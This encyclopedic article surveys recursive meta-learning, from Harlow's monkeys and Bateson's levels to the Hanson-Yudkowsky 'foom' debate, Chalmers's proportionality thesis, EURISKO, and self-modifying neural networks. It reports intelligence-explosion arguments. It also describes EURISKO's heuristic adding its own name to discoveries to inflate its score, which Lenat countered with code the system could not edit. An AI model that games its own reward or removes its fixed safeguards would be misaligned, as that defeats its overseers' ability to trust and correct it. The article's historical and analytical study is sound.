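# Recursive meta-learning: whether learning to learn can compound, and why gains may fade at higher levels

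## Levels of learning and the origin of the idea

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is the improvement of a learning process through experience with many tasks. An animal, person or machine that has learned to learn masters new tasks faster, or from fewer examples, than earlier ones. Recursive meta-learning also improves the process that improves learning, then the process that improves that one, and so on. Psychologists studied learning to learn in the 1940s, and since the 1980s computer scientists have tried to build the whole series into machines. Much of the interest comes from the possibility of bootstrapping, in which each gain in ability helps produce the next without matching help from outside. If bootstrapping works, a machine of modest ability could in principle make itself highly capable.

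### A ladder of levels

A student preparing for a mathematics exam can illustrate the levels of learning. At level 0 she solves problems with what she already knows. At level 1 she studies, and can then solve problems she couldn't solve before. At level 2 she changes how she studies. She notices that she remembers little from rereading the textbook, switches to testing herself, and learns more from each later hour of study. At level 3 she changes how she finds study methods. She used to copy her friends, but now she tries each new method for a week, compares her marks and keeps the best. At level 4 she would get better at running such comparisons, and the series could in principle continue without limit.

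Only level 0 earns marks. A better way of comparing study methods helps her only once she has used it to find a better method and studied with that method.

A neural network has the same ladder. The network is a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. With its weights fixed, it performs a task, such as labelling photographs, and that is level 0. Level 1 is training. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs fall from the right ones, and a rule for changing the weights so that the loss goes down. The usual rule is gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and then moves the weight the other way:

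new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Ordinary training, at level 1, repeatedly updates a model's parameters but doesn't change the step size, which someone has to choose beforehand. Such a setting is called a hyperparameter. A procedure that tunes the step size, or replaces the whole update rule with a better one, works at level 2. Anything that improves the tuning procedure works at level 3.

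A network with a single weight w and the loss (w − 3)² is small enough to follow by hand. The best weight is 3. Starting from 0, the slope is −6, so a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.6, and the weight needs 26 steps to come within a hundredth of 3. A step size of 0.5 gets there in one step. A step size of 1.1 moves the weight to 6.6, further from 3 than it began, and each later step increases the error. If the learner faces many such tasks that differ only in the target, a level-2 procedure can settle on 0.5 after a few of them and then solve each of the rest in one step. On a task with a steeper loss, 5(w − 3)², the same step size multiplies the size of the error by four at every step. If the level-2 procedure tries 0.01, then 0.02, and so on, it needs fifty trials to reach 0.5. Level 3 could find a better search that needs fewer trials, but no search can find a step size that solves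 these tasks in fewer than one step.

### Inner and outer loops

Programmers usually write levels 1 and 2 as two loops, one inside the other. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, give the standard account. The inner loop trains a model on one task. The outer loop changes how the inner loop learns, so that the models coming out of it do better by some outer measure, for instance accuracy on fresh examples or speed of learning. Write θ for the weights and ω for everything that fixes how the inner loop learns: the step size, the starting weights, perhaps the loss itself. Then the two loops solve two nested problems:

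- Inner loop: for a given ω, find the θ that minimises the task loss on the task's training data.
- Outer loop: find the ω for which the resulting θ, summed over all the tasks, gives the lowest outer loss on data held back from training.

The inner loop depends on ω but cannot change it while running. For the outer loop, a complete training run on one task is a single example, just as one labelled photograph is for the inner loop. Level 3 would add a third loop around these two. In practice the loops have to stop somewhere, and Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) point out in *Self-Referential Meta Learning* that human engineers then design the top one. Self-referential systems, which modify themselves, are an attempt to remove the need for that human design.

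Authors number the levels differently, and Hospedales and colleagues complain that the word "meta-learning" is used inconsistently. The scheme closest to the one above is the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972), which starts at "zero learning" and continues in Roman numerals. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber counts only the levels above ordinary learning, so the "first meta-level" in *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987) is level 2 in the scheme above. From here on, level numbers follow the first two columns.

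| Level | What happens there | Bateson | Hospedales and colleagues | Schmidhuber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | performs a task | zero learning | trained model | solution program |
| 1 | learns the task | Learning I | inner loop | learning method |
| 2 | improves the learning | Learning II | outer loop | meta-level |
| 3 | improves that improvement | Learning III | – | meta-meta-level |

### Monkeys, porpoises and Bateson's doubts

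The best-known early demonstration of level 2 used rhesus monkeys. In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow gave each monkey 344 problems. In each problem, the monkey saw a new pair of objects, one of which hid a reward, for a handful of trials. The monkey had to guess on the first trial, so the second trial showed whether it had learned anything from the first. According to Medin's 1972 review, *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, the monkeys chose correctly on the second trial 52% of the time in the first eight problems, which is close to chance, and over 90% of the time in the last 112. Because the objects were new each time, the monkeys could not have improved by remembering old answers.

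Harlow concluded that the monkeys had acquired "a generalized ability to learn any discrimination problem". Medin thought that expectations of reward, spreading from one problem to similar ones, could explain the result without any complex abstraction. The evidence on whether variety in training mattered was also mixed. In one experiment, 2,000 trials on just six problems gave monkeys no visible advantage on new ones. In another, animals that had trained on four objects, shuffled into 216 problems, did excellently at once. The monkeys did learn to learn, but Harlow's claim about "any discrimination problem" applies only to choices between two objects.

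Bateson wanted a theory of the whole series, modelled on the physics of motion, in which position changes at some speed and the speed can also change. In zero learning, a creature responds in a fixed way, right or wrong. Learning I corrects choices within a given set of alternatives. Learning II changes the process of Learning I, for example by revising the set of alternatives, and Learning III changes the process of Learning II. One of Bateson's examples of Learning II is a porpoise whose trainers rewarded only behaviour that they had not rewarded in earlier sessions. For fourteen sessions the animal mostly repeated whatever had last earned a fish, and it grew so upset that the trainers had to give it unearned rewards. In the fifteenth session it performed eight distinct behaviours, four of which nobody had seen in the species before.

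Bateson's levels are levels of change, which can be for the worse. An animal that has long received food whatever it does may come to expect this everywhere, and then be slow to discover that in a new setting its own actions bring the food. Bateson still counts this as Learning II. Even when Learning II helps, the gains may stop. Bateson cites the psychologist Clark Hull's experiments on memorising syllables, in which people got better at memorising from session to session until each levelled off at their own limit.

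Bateson was doubtful about the upper levels. He thought Learning III was "difficult and rare even in human beings" because the habits people acquire at level 2 tend to confirm themselves: someone who believes in magic does not give it up when a spell fails. His examples of Learning III came from psychotherapy and religious conversion, and he allowed that it might reduce Learning II as easily as increase it. He wrote that Learning IV probably does not occur in any adult organism on Earth, but that evolution, combined with individual development, achieves it by producing creatures that can reach level 3. He based these arguments on logic and clinical lore, and had no measurements of level 3. At the end of a separate lecture on schizophrenia, he discussed the limits of control in human relationships and compared such hierarchies to reversing a truck with trailers attached. One trailer is hard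 to steer, and with a second the driver's control is almost negligible. The comparison is an early illustration of influence fading with each added level, but it is not evidence that this happens.

### From better tools to machines that design machines

Engineers were more hopeful. Engelbart (1962), in a report on strengthening human thought with computers, imagined a user demonstrating a future system. The user has learned to set out arguments and work plans in a form that a computer can search and rearrange, and he can "turn right around and apply this toward improving" that skill. He spends about five minutes of every hour going over feedback on his own working methods, and this nearly always changes how he works in the next hour. The scene was fictional, but Engelbart's centre at the Stanford Research Institute did make a policy of doing its own work with the tools it was developing,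 and he called the wider strategy "bootstrapping". People still made the improvements, and he saw the computer only as a support.

The statistician Irving John Good suggested in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could take over from people the work of designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the famous version of the argument. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected the result to be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

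Good's argument starts with a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, so it doesn't show how a modest learner could get that far. It also doesn't include an estimate of how much each redesign adds. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the machines would keep improving forever, but their capability would approach a limit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-authored by Schmidhuber, makes the more general criticism that Good offered no mathematical or algorithmic framework.

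Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis tried to provide the algorithms. Its subtitle ends with "the meta-meta-meta-... hook", and it starts from the idea that a learner should treat every problem as at least two, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it. "Of course we do not want to stop at the first meta-level!" Schmidhuber adds. One of the thesis's methods used genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by varying them and keeping those that score best. In *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, Schmidhuber (2020) recalls applying genetic programming to itself so that it would evolve better ways of evolving programs, with further levels above that.

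Another inspiration was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that could edit its own problem-solving rules of thumb. According to Ren and colleagues, Schmidhuber noticed that the user had to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules by hand, and so supplied much of the judgement that a self-improving system would need to have itself. Schmidhuber's thesis did not solve this problem in practice. He conceded that the experiments showed no concrete case of self-reference and that the computers of the day were far less powerful than the scheme would need.

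### Improving repeatedly and improving the improver

A rising score is poor evidence that anything above level 1 has changed. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program got better with experience, but its learning algorithm stayed as he wrote it, so Ren and colleagues class it as a learning system rather than a self-improving one. In the one-weight example, each of the 26 steps at a step size of 0.1 is an improvement, but the improver (the part of a system that makes the changes) is no better at the end than at the start.

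Bateson told the two apart with a test taken from experiments on reversal learning. An animal learns that one signal calls for one response and a second signal for another. The experimenter then switches the meanings, waits until the animal has relearned them, and switches them again. If the tenth reversal takes fewer trials than the first, the animal has learned something about reversals, which is level 2, but if it takes just as many, the animal has only replaced one lesson with another each time. The same reasoning applies to level 3. A student who moves from rereading to self-testing, and later from self-testing to flashcards, has changed her study method twice. She has reached level 3 only if she has become better at finding methods, so that her second search went faster than the first or turned up more.

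Bateson's test shows whether a higher level has improved, but for bootstrapping the size of the improvement also matters. This raises two questions. The first is whether gains at successive levels compound, each making the next at least as large, or fade until another level adds almost nothing. The second is whether learning to learn dependably raises performance in general, or only on tasks that resemble the ones it came from. Harlow measured skill at choosing between two objects, and the step size that solved a whole family of tasks in one step made the steeper task impossible.

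## How gains at several levels could compound

The argument that learning to learn can compound combines the idea that improvements at different levels strengthen one another with the idea that a system could make those improvements itself. The full argument requires four premises.

1. Link: a gain at one level speeds up improvement at the level directly below.
2. Steadiness: a level keeps adding at the same rate, however far the level below has already improved.
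3. Loop: the system can use its improved performance to improve its own higher levels.
4. Proportion: each round of self-improvement brings a gain at least as large as the last round's.

If Link and Steadiness hold, a learner with several levels learns faster as it goes, though someone outside it may have to build and run those levels. If Loop also holds, the learner no longer needs that outside help. If Proportion holds too, the gains never fade away, and even a modest learner could reach any degree of ability given enough rounds.

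For the student preparing for her exam, Link holds if a better way of comparing study methods helps her find better methods sooner. Steadiness fails if her tenth new method helps less than her first. Loop holds if the mathematics she is learning makes her better at comparing methods, as some statistics might. Proportion is much harder to judge from one student's experience, because it concerns the size of gains over many rounds.

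### Adding up the levels

Suppose a single number measures performance. Level 1 raises it at some speed, level 2 raises that speed, level 3 raises the rate at which the speed rises, and so on, much as in Bateson's comparison with position and speed. Let a_k be the starting strength of level k, so a_0 is the initial performance and a_1 is the initial speed of learning.

With level 1 alone, performance after time t is a_0 + a_1 t. Level 2 adds a_2 to the speed of learning in each unit of time, so by time t the extra speed is a_2 t. It built up from nothing, so on average it was half that, and level 2 has contributed a_2 t²/2. The same reasoning gives a_3 t³/6 for level 3. In general:

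performance after time t = the sum, over all levels k, of a_k t^k / k!

Here k! means 1 × 2 × … × k, and 0! is 1. The table gives each level's contribution when every starting strength is 1.

| Level | t = 1 | t = 3 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 4.5 | 167 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 3.4 | 417 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 2.0 | 833 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 1,389 |
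| all higher levels | 0.0002 | 0.7 | 19,160 |
| total | 2.7 | 20.1 | 22,026 |

In the long run, more levels mean faster growth. If the stack ends at level n, performance eventually grows in proportion to t^n. If the stack never ends, performance is e^t (e is about 2.718), so it grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69 units of time.

Over a fixed period, though, the high levels add very little. Level k contributes t/k times as much as the level below it, so contributions rise until k reaches t and then shrink. At t = 3 the total is e³, about 20, and a learner that stopped at level 6 would lose less than 4% of it. At t = 10 the same learner would lose 87%. The number of levels worth having therefore depends on how much time the learner has.

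Equal starting strengths are a generous assumption. If each level starts half as strong as the one below, growth is still exponential, but the exponent halves and the total at t = 3 is 4.5 instead of 20. The contributions of high levels would stop shrinking only if starting strengths grew from level to level about as fast as the factorials.

Gains at different levels also multiply in the formula. If every level becomes 20% more effective at improving the one below, level 1's contribution rises by 20%, level 2's by 44% because it passes through two links, and level 3's by 73%. At t = 3, the total rises from 20 to about 37. Losses multiply in the same way, so if every link becomes 20% less effective, the total falls from 20 to 11.

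Alyssa Vance (2011), in *Levels of Action*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, applies similar reasoning to everyday life. Working on a task adds to a person's output, while taking a class that improves their skill multiplies it. Ten typing classes that each raise speed by 20% make a typist about 6.2 times as fast (1.2^10), but a typist who only takes classes produces nothing. In a longer chain, mathematics helps science, science helps engineering and engineering raises productivity. If one step fails, for instance because the science and the engineering are in different fields, the mathematics contributes nothing. Vance therefore accepts Link only where a project includes every step down to the lowest level, and thinks including them all gets much harder with each level added.

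The figure of 6.2 depends on each class adding a fifth of the typist's *current* speed. If each class instead added four words a minute to a typist who started at twenty, ten classes would only triple the speed. A commenter on the essay rejected Steadiness, pointing out that by Vance's arithmetic a hundred classes would take this typist to 1.6 billion words a minute, and that payoffs of this kind tend to be roughly logarithmic, with each class adding less than the last. Another commenter replied that the claim about compounding fits complementary skills better than repeated classes in one skill. Typing and programming do multiply each other's value, but the objection still applies to a hundred typing classes.

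### An evolving population with several orders of change

Lu, Towers and Foerster (2023), in *Arbitrary Order Meta-Learning with Simple Population-Based Evolution*, used an artificial world in which Link and Steadiness hold by design to test whether plain evolution would exploit them. Running a separate loop for each level quickly becomes unstable and needs a lot of computation as levels are added, whereas evolution might need only one loop. The test world came from Frans (2021), *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective*, which had argued that a genome with a strong capacity to adapt and a good meta-learner meet the same objective of high performance after some number of learning steps.

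Each individual in this world is a list of numbers. The first is its fitness, which decides whether it survives. In every generation, each number except the last changes by an amount that the next number determines, and the last mutates at random. The numbers form levels with fitness at the bottom, and each number above it adds what the paper calls an order.

Whether evolution improves the higher numbers depends on how many parents survive. Suppose only the fittest individual does. All its children inherit the same list. If one child's second number then mutates upwards, that child is no fitter than it would have been otherwise, because the change affects fitness only a generation later. Selection therefore doesn't favour it over its siblings. Only one sibling becomes the next parent and the rest are lost, so the second number drifts at random.

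When several parents survive, their lines of descent can compete. A parent with a higher second number has fitter offspring in the next generation, and its line gradually takes over. A better third number takes one more generation to affect fitness, and a better fourth takes another, but selection can act on them all as long as rival lines last long enough. Lu and colleagues proved that selection favors higher orders when several individuals are kept, but not when only the single best is. With several kept and n orders, fitness grows in proportion to t^n, as in the series above. They also tried a self-referential version, in which the top number governs its own change, and its fitness grew exponentially, as it would with an endless stack of orders.

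These proofs show that a single simple process can find gains at every order where they exist, but they can't tell us whether real tasks offer such gains, because in the modeled world fitness can rise forever and every level always helps the one below.

In the same paper, Lu and colleagues also tested forecasting, in which a learner predicts later values in a series of numbers, and found that higher-order meta-learning improved performance. The benefit of an added order should depend on the series. A curve such as t² changes at a changing rate, so a learner can make use of an ability to adjust its own acceleration. A straight line changes at a constant rate, so the same ability should bring no benefit and might add some random variation. The link could therefore hold on one task and fail on another.

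Some of the same researchers later worked on more practical problems. In *Higher Order and Self-Referential Evolution for Population-Based Methods*, Coward and colleagues (2024) let mutation rates evolve in methods that tune hyperparameters and choose the order of training tasks. Letting rates evolve usually just moves the difficulty up a level, because someone still has to set the rate at which the rates mutate. Self-referential mutation made the methods less sensitive to those initial settings, which is a useful gain in reliability but far from exponential growth.

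### The gain ratio

Proportion is a premise about rounds. In one round, a system uses all it has, at whatever level, to improve itself once. The gain ratio q is the size of one round's gain divided by the size of the previous round's. If the first gain is g and q stays the same, the total gain is g + gq + gq² + …, and there are three cases:

- If q is below 1, the total never exceeds g / (1 − q), however many rounds there are.
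- If q is exactly 1, every round adds the same amount and growth is steady.
- If q is above 1, every round adds more than the last and growth accelerates.

The next table shows the total gain when the first round adds 10 points.

| q | after 3 rounds | after 10 | after 50 | limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 27.1 | 65 | 99.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 500 | none |
| 1.1 | 33.1 | 159 | 11,639 | none |

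After three rounds, a system that will never gain more than 100 points is only six points behind one whose gains will grow without limit. A short run of successful rounds is therefore weak evidence about bootstrapping unless someone has measured the individual gains precisely.

In practice q can change from round to round, and the three cases don't cover every pattern that results. If each round's gain is 10 divided by the round number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the gains keep shrinking, yet their total eventually passes any figure. The growth is very slow, and the total takes more than 12,000 rounds to reach 100. This is roughly the logarithmic pattern that Vance's critic had in mind. A stack with a fixed number of levels behaves differently. If its performance follows t², it goes 1, 4, 9, 16, and the gains of 3, 5 and 7 keep growing while q falls from 1.67 to 1.4 and on towards 1.

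The value of q also depends on the scale. If a machine's speed goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, the gains are 1, 2 and 4, so q is 2. If progress is measured in doublings instead, every round adds one, so q is 1. A claim that gains are growing or fading therefore means little unless the scale is known. Because q compares one round with the next, growth per year also depends on how long each round takes.

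### Yudkowsky's case for stalling or exploding

In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a machine able to rewrite itself would almost certainly improve either much faster or much slower than steady growth. He made the argument in a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Yudkowsky observed that nearly all improvement on Earth has come from improvers that stayed much the same. Natural selection produced cats, but cats did not change how natural selection works. People invented science, but science has not changed the basic design of their brains. He called the unchanging part a "protected" meta level. Changes occasionally reached it. Sex, for example, altered natural selection by letting it recombine genes, and Yudkowsky thought that everything went faster after such events.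 A machine that understood and could redesign all of its own workings would have no protected level. In terms of the premises, this machine would have Loop, which evolution and human history have mostly lacked.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, illustrated the difference with a bond. An investor who sets the interest aside accumulates it linearly, y = mt, where m is the yearly return. An investor who buys more bonds with the interest earns in proportion to the current holding, dy/dt = my, so the holding grows exponentially. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving machine either to "peter out" because its improvements failed to yield further ones, or to "go FOOM", slang for an extremely fast rise in ability. He thought a gentle rise was unlikely because returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he called a narrow "keyhole". In terms of the gain ratio, he expected q to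 be clearly below 1 or clearly above it.

A commenter called this a false dichotomy because m can take any value, which is correct as a point about the equation. A quantity growing exponentially at 2% a year doubles in 35 years; at 200%, it doubles in about four months. No particular rate in between separates slow growth from fast. The middle ground is also more than a narrow gap. If the rate of improvement rises with the square root of ability instead of with ability itself, ability follows a t² curve, which neither stalls nor explodes.

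Yudkowsky answered another critic in the comments by restating the claim in terms of time. He argued that growth can in principle happen at any speed and that only a small range of speeds would look gradual to people, so a machine would probably improve either far too slowly or far too fast for them to follow. The critic replied that people would do most of the early work of improving such a machine, possibly for many years, so its pace would at first depend on theirs. The restated claim avoids the mathematical objection, but it depends on how wide a range of speeds is plausible, which Yudkowsky had no measurements of.

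Yudkowsky's evidence for Proportion came from human evolution. He used it to argue that each equal step up in intelligence need not take exponentially more rewriting than the last. He said natural selection had acted on the human line with roughly constant strength and had not needed exponentially more time for each step. If so, improvements to brains did not become drastically harder to find over that period. But natural selection itself did not improve in this case, so the example can't show what q would be for a system that improves its own improver. Yudkowsky called the argument "mere analogic reasoning".

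### Hanson's appeal to history

Hanson (2008), in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, read Yudkowsky as ranking innovations by their effect on growth. New kinds of improver, such as natural selection and human culture, ranked highest. Changes to how an existing improver works (cells, sex, writing and science) came next, followed by ordinary inventions. If this ranking is right, the biggest jumps in growth should coincide with the highest-ranked changes. Hanson agreed that a higher-level change is probably stronger than a lower-level one, other things being equal, but he thought level matters less than Yudkowsky did.

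Hanson did not find that pattern. Of five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago, perhaps two changed how natural selection works, and none was the arrival of a new improver, though he admitted that the record is poor. He judged three more recent accelerations, the arrival of humans, farming and industry, to be similar in size, whereas Yudkowsky's ranking implies that the first should be far larger. Writing also seemed an unlikely cause of farming, because few people could write and what they wrote did little to help farmers. Hanson thought people took up farming once they had gathered enough small discoveries about plants and animals to live in one place. He guessed that the key to industry was networks of specialists, which needed an economy of a certain size.

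Another of Hanson's examples was Engelbart, whose centre tried to improve its tools by using them. Hanson considered this close to an ideal test, because computers were perhaps the best tools ever made for improving other tools, and Engelbart understood this earlier than almost anyone. In 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Yet its tools did not make it radically productive, even at improving its tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

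Hanson's historical evidence thus counts against a strong version of Link, which says that a change at a higher level matters more than an ordinary one. He also questioned the conclusion Yudkowsky drew from Loop, arguing that a machine with full power to alter its own higher levels need not have "anything like the wisdom to usefully make such changes".

Yudkowsky replied that growth in population or output is a poor measure of how well an improver works. A new kind of wolf might be 20% better at hunting and use 10% more energy. As it replaced the old kind, the number of wolves the land could support would fall, even though natural selection had produced a better hunter. He would rather measure how quickly new adaptations replace old ones. He also suggested that farming did act on a higher level indirectly, because it supported many more brains and eventually let some people specialise. In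 Engelbart's case, he thought the main difference was how fast and how directly a system's output feeds back into the system itself, since Engelbart's team had better tools but the same brains as before.

A reader in a later LessWrong discussion of the exchange added that the higher the level of a change, the longer its effect takes to reach the bottom level. In the series, a level-3 strength of 1 adds only 0.17 to performance after one unit of time, but 4.5 after three. A real improvement at a high level might therefore cause no sudden jump in the historical record. These replies weaken Hanson's test considerably, but they also leave Yudkowsky's ranking without historical support. Hanson said that if the theory could not be connected to history, he hoped there were other data behind it.

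### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form in *The Singularity* (2010), which imagines a series of machines in which each designs the next. The argument depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. Each gain is 1.1 times the last, so q is 1.1 when gains are measured in units of intelligence.

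Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for some ability, such as programming, in which greater skill makes a system proportionately better at building systems with that same skill. The argument extends to other abilities only if they rise along with that one. Good's series started with a superhuman machine, but a system far below human intelligence could also start one if it could already make itself, or a successor, significantly more intelligent. Chalmers added that humans are the clearest case of a system that can do this, and that it isn't obvious that any less intelligent system can.

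Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. A 10% increase in intelligence might lead to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. With this gain ratio of one half, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting level, even if the sequence continued forever. Chalmers still found the proportionality thesis plausible, because small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design. His example was Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of comparable importance. But this example concerns a product, and it would support the thesis only if Turing's machine had been better than Turing at designing the next one.

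The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of improvements reaches a limit if each is exponentially smaller than the last. Chalmers replied that his argument defines every step as having at least a fixed minimum size, so a series of shrinking steps is not a counterexample to its logic. Whether machines could keep taking steps of that size remains open, and McDermott's doubt that they could is a rejection of Proportion. Chalmers agreed that the prospects for an intelligence explosion may depend largely on this question, and he was disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on it.

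The same reply describes a parody that a teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested. A superteacher is someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" should follow. Teachers already train teachers, so Loop holds, but no such explosion has occurred. Chalmers thought Proportion was one likely point of failure. A teacher who is 10% better than a colleague doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the limits of the human brain may make returns diminish as teachers get better. He allowed that designing AI might differ from teaching in both respects.

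## Replacing the stack of levels with one self-modifying system

Teachers who train other teachers use the same skill at two levels. A machine built as a stack of loops instead has a separate loop for each level, and engineers have to design the top one. They could add another loop to improve it, but then nothing would improve the new loop. Adding levels by hand can't end this infinite regress.

The proposed alternative to a stack of levels is a system whose improver can change itself. Suppose a program solves problems and also edits programs, including itself. A change to how it edits then affects its later edits, which may include further changes to how it edits. One program does the work of level 2, level 3 and every level above, without anyone building each level separately.

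Self-reference is therefore a way of building Loop into a machine. Hanson objected that being able to change its own higher levels doesn't make a system good at changing them. Lenat's EURISKO was an early test of this objection.

### EURISKO and the heuristics that edited heuristics

Lenat wrote EURISKO because his earlier program, AM, had stopped producing new ideas. AM explored mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb. When two concepts shared some examples, one heuristic made the shared examples a new concept, and this led AM to the prime numbers. But AM could not find new heuristics, and the ones it had were a poor fit for the new fields it uncovered. The obvious remedy was to have the program explore heuristics as well. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* reports that this was much harder than it had looked.

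EURISKO stored heuristics in the same form as any other concept, as a list of labelled entries for conditions, actions, past usefulness and so on. A heuristic that could alter concepts could therefore alter heuristics too. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, describes one such episode:

1. One heuristic had a long record of success, and another heuristic recommended generalising anything with such a record.
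2. EURISKO made a copy of the successful heuristic with looser conditions. The original required several tests to hold together, and the copy required only one of them.
3. The copy passed its first, quick check for relevance more often but turned out to be useful no more often, so EURISKO deleted it.
4. EURISKO then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One of them forbade replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.
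5. It gave each new heuristic only some chance of being followed, recorded the results and eventually kept two.

When heuristics guide a search for good designs, the search is level 1, finding better heuristics is level 2, and a rule for changing heuristics is a small improvement at level 3.

EURISKO's best-known success was in a wargame in which players spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Most entrants in the 1981 US tournament brought about 20 large ships. EURISKO won with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and carrying many small weapons. The organisers changed the rules to remove the loopholes it had found, but in 1982 EURISKO won again with a different fleet. One heuristic it had learned in the first year, that the best choice is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme, still helped it design a fleet under the new rules.

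But EURISKO had help from Lenat, who pruned its heuristics by hand roughly every 12 hours of running time and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and the program 40%, and thought neither could have won without the other. In mathematics, EURISKO considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours. Eleven were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful heuristic specific to the mathematics it was exploring.

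Lenat attributed much of the difficulty to how he had written the heuristics. At first each consisted of two long pieces of code, one for the conditions and one for the action, and nearly every edit ruined them. He then split them into many short entries, each with a known purpose. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, the same kinds of edit began to produce useful heuristics. EURISKO helped with this redesign by proposing new kinds of entry, about one for every seven heuristics it found. Lenat also let EURISKO try to improve its control code, which chose what to work on next, but the changes "always resulted in bugs".

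One heuristic soon reached nearly the highest possible score for usefulness. Lenat found that whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics could have edited the code of any safeguard against this, so Lenat set aside a small body of code that the rest of the system could not change. This brought back the fixed top level that self-reference was supposed to remove.

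In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) argued that the process stopped because the system knew too little. People learn mostly at the edge of what they already know, he argued, so a system that knows little learns slowly. By his estimate, EURISKO knew around ten thousand things and a six-year-old child around a billion. On this account, a self-improving program might eventually speed up, but only if it started with much more knowledge, so Lenat began entering everyday knowledge into a computer by hand.

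Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, offered a different explanation after partly rebuilding both programs. He argued that a discovery program can continue only if it can use its discoveries as raw material for more. AM arrived at numbers by noticing that some lists have the same length and choosing a standard list to represent each length. The heuristic responsible worked only once, because it could recognise only a few kinds of grouping, all based on simple changes to lists, and the standard lists it produced had no structure left for it to group. If Haase is right, Loop requires a system that can both edit itself and build on the results.

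Both explanations come from people who built such programs, and for decades few others could examine EURISKO. In 2023, after Lenat's death, a programmer found its source code in a public archive. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that another user has since run it almost unchanged. Researchers could now measure how far EURISKO gets without Lenat's nightly pruning.

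### Networks that rewrite their own weights

Small edits to a program often break it, whereas a neural network usually still works after small changes to its weights. In 1993 Schmidhuber proposed a network that could change its own weights while running. Some of its outputs selected a weight by its address and gave it a new value. The changed weights influenced which changes the network made next. In principle such a network could learn, learn to learn, and so on, without a separate mechanism for each level.

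Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, built a practical version. A weight matrix is a grid of weights that a network multiplies by its input. In their design, each step goes as follows:

1. The matrix multiplies the input, which gives the ordinary output and three extra results: a key, a query and a learning rate.
2. Multiplying the key by the matrix gives the value that the matrix currently associates with that key.
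3. Multiplying the query by the matrix gives a new value.
4. The matrix changes so that the key will give something closer to the new value. The learning rate sets how much closer.

In the simplest case, if the matrix currently returns 2 for a key, the new value is 10 and the rate is 0.25, the matrix will return 4 for that key after the update. The changed matrix then produces the next key, query and rate, so the update also affects how the matrix modifies itself next.

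The network cannot set every weight independently in a single step. A 1,000 by 1,000 grid has a million weights, but the network computes only a few thousand numbers per step. To change every weight, it multiplies these numbers in pairs, using a formula that it cannot change. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) prove in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* that any network that controls all its own variables has to reuse numbers in some such way.

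Irie and colleagues compared their network with DeltaNet, a similar design in which a fixed set of weights updates a second set. Each network saw a few labelled images from five new classes and then had to label another image. With one photograph per class, both were right 47.0% of the time. With five, the self-referential network scored 61.4% and DeltaNet 62.7%. Being able to change how it adapts should help a network more when the task changes, so another test switched without warning from handwritten characters to photographs. After the switch, the self-referential network scored 53.3% and DeltaNet 50.4%, a modest advantage that fits the theory's prediction.

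However, gradient descent had set the network's starting weights over many training tasks, and those weights contained its initial procedure for modifying itself. The system therefore still had an outer loop, which the network could not change.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber tried to remove that loop as well. Their method starts with a self-modifying network whose weights are random and keeps a pool of networks descended from it. It repeatedly picks a network from the pool, lets it run and change itself for a while, and adds the result to the pool. Only the networks themselves determine how their weights change, but those with higher average rewards run more often.

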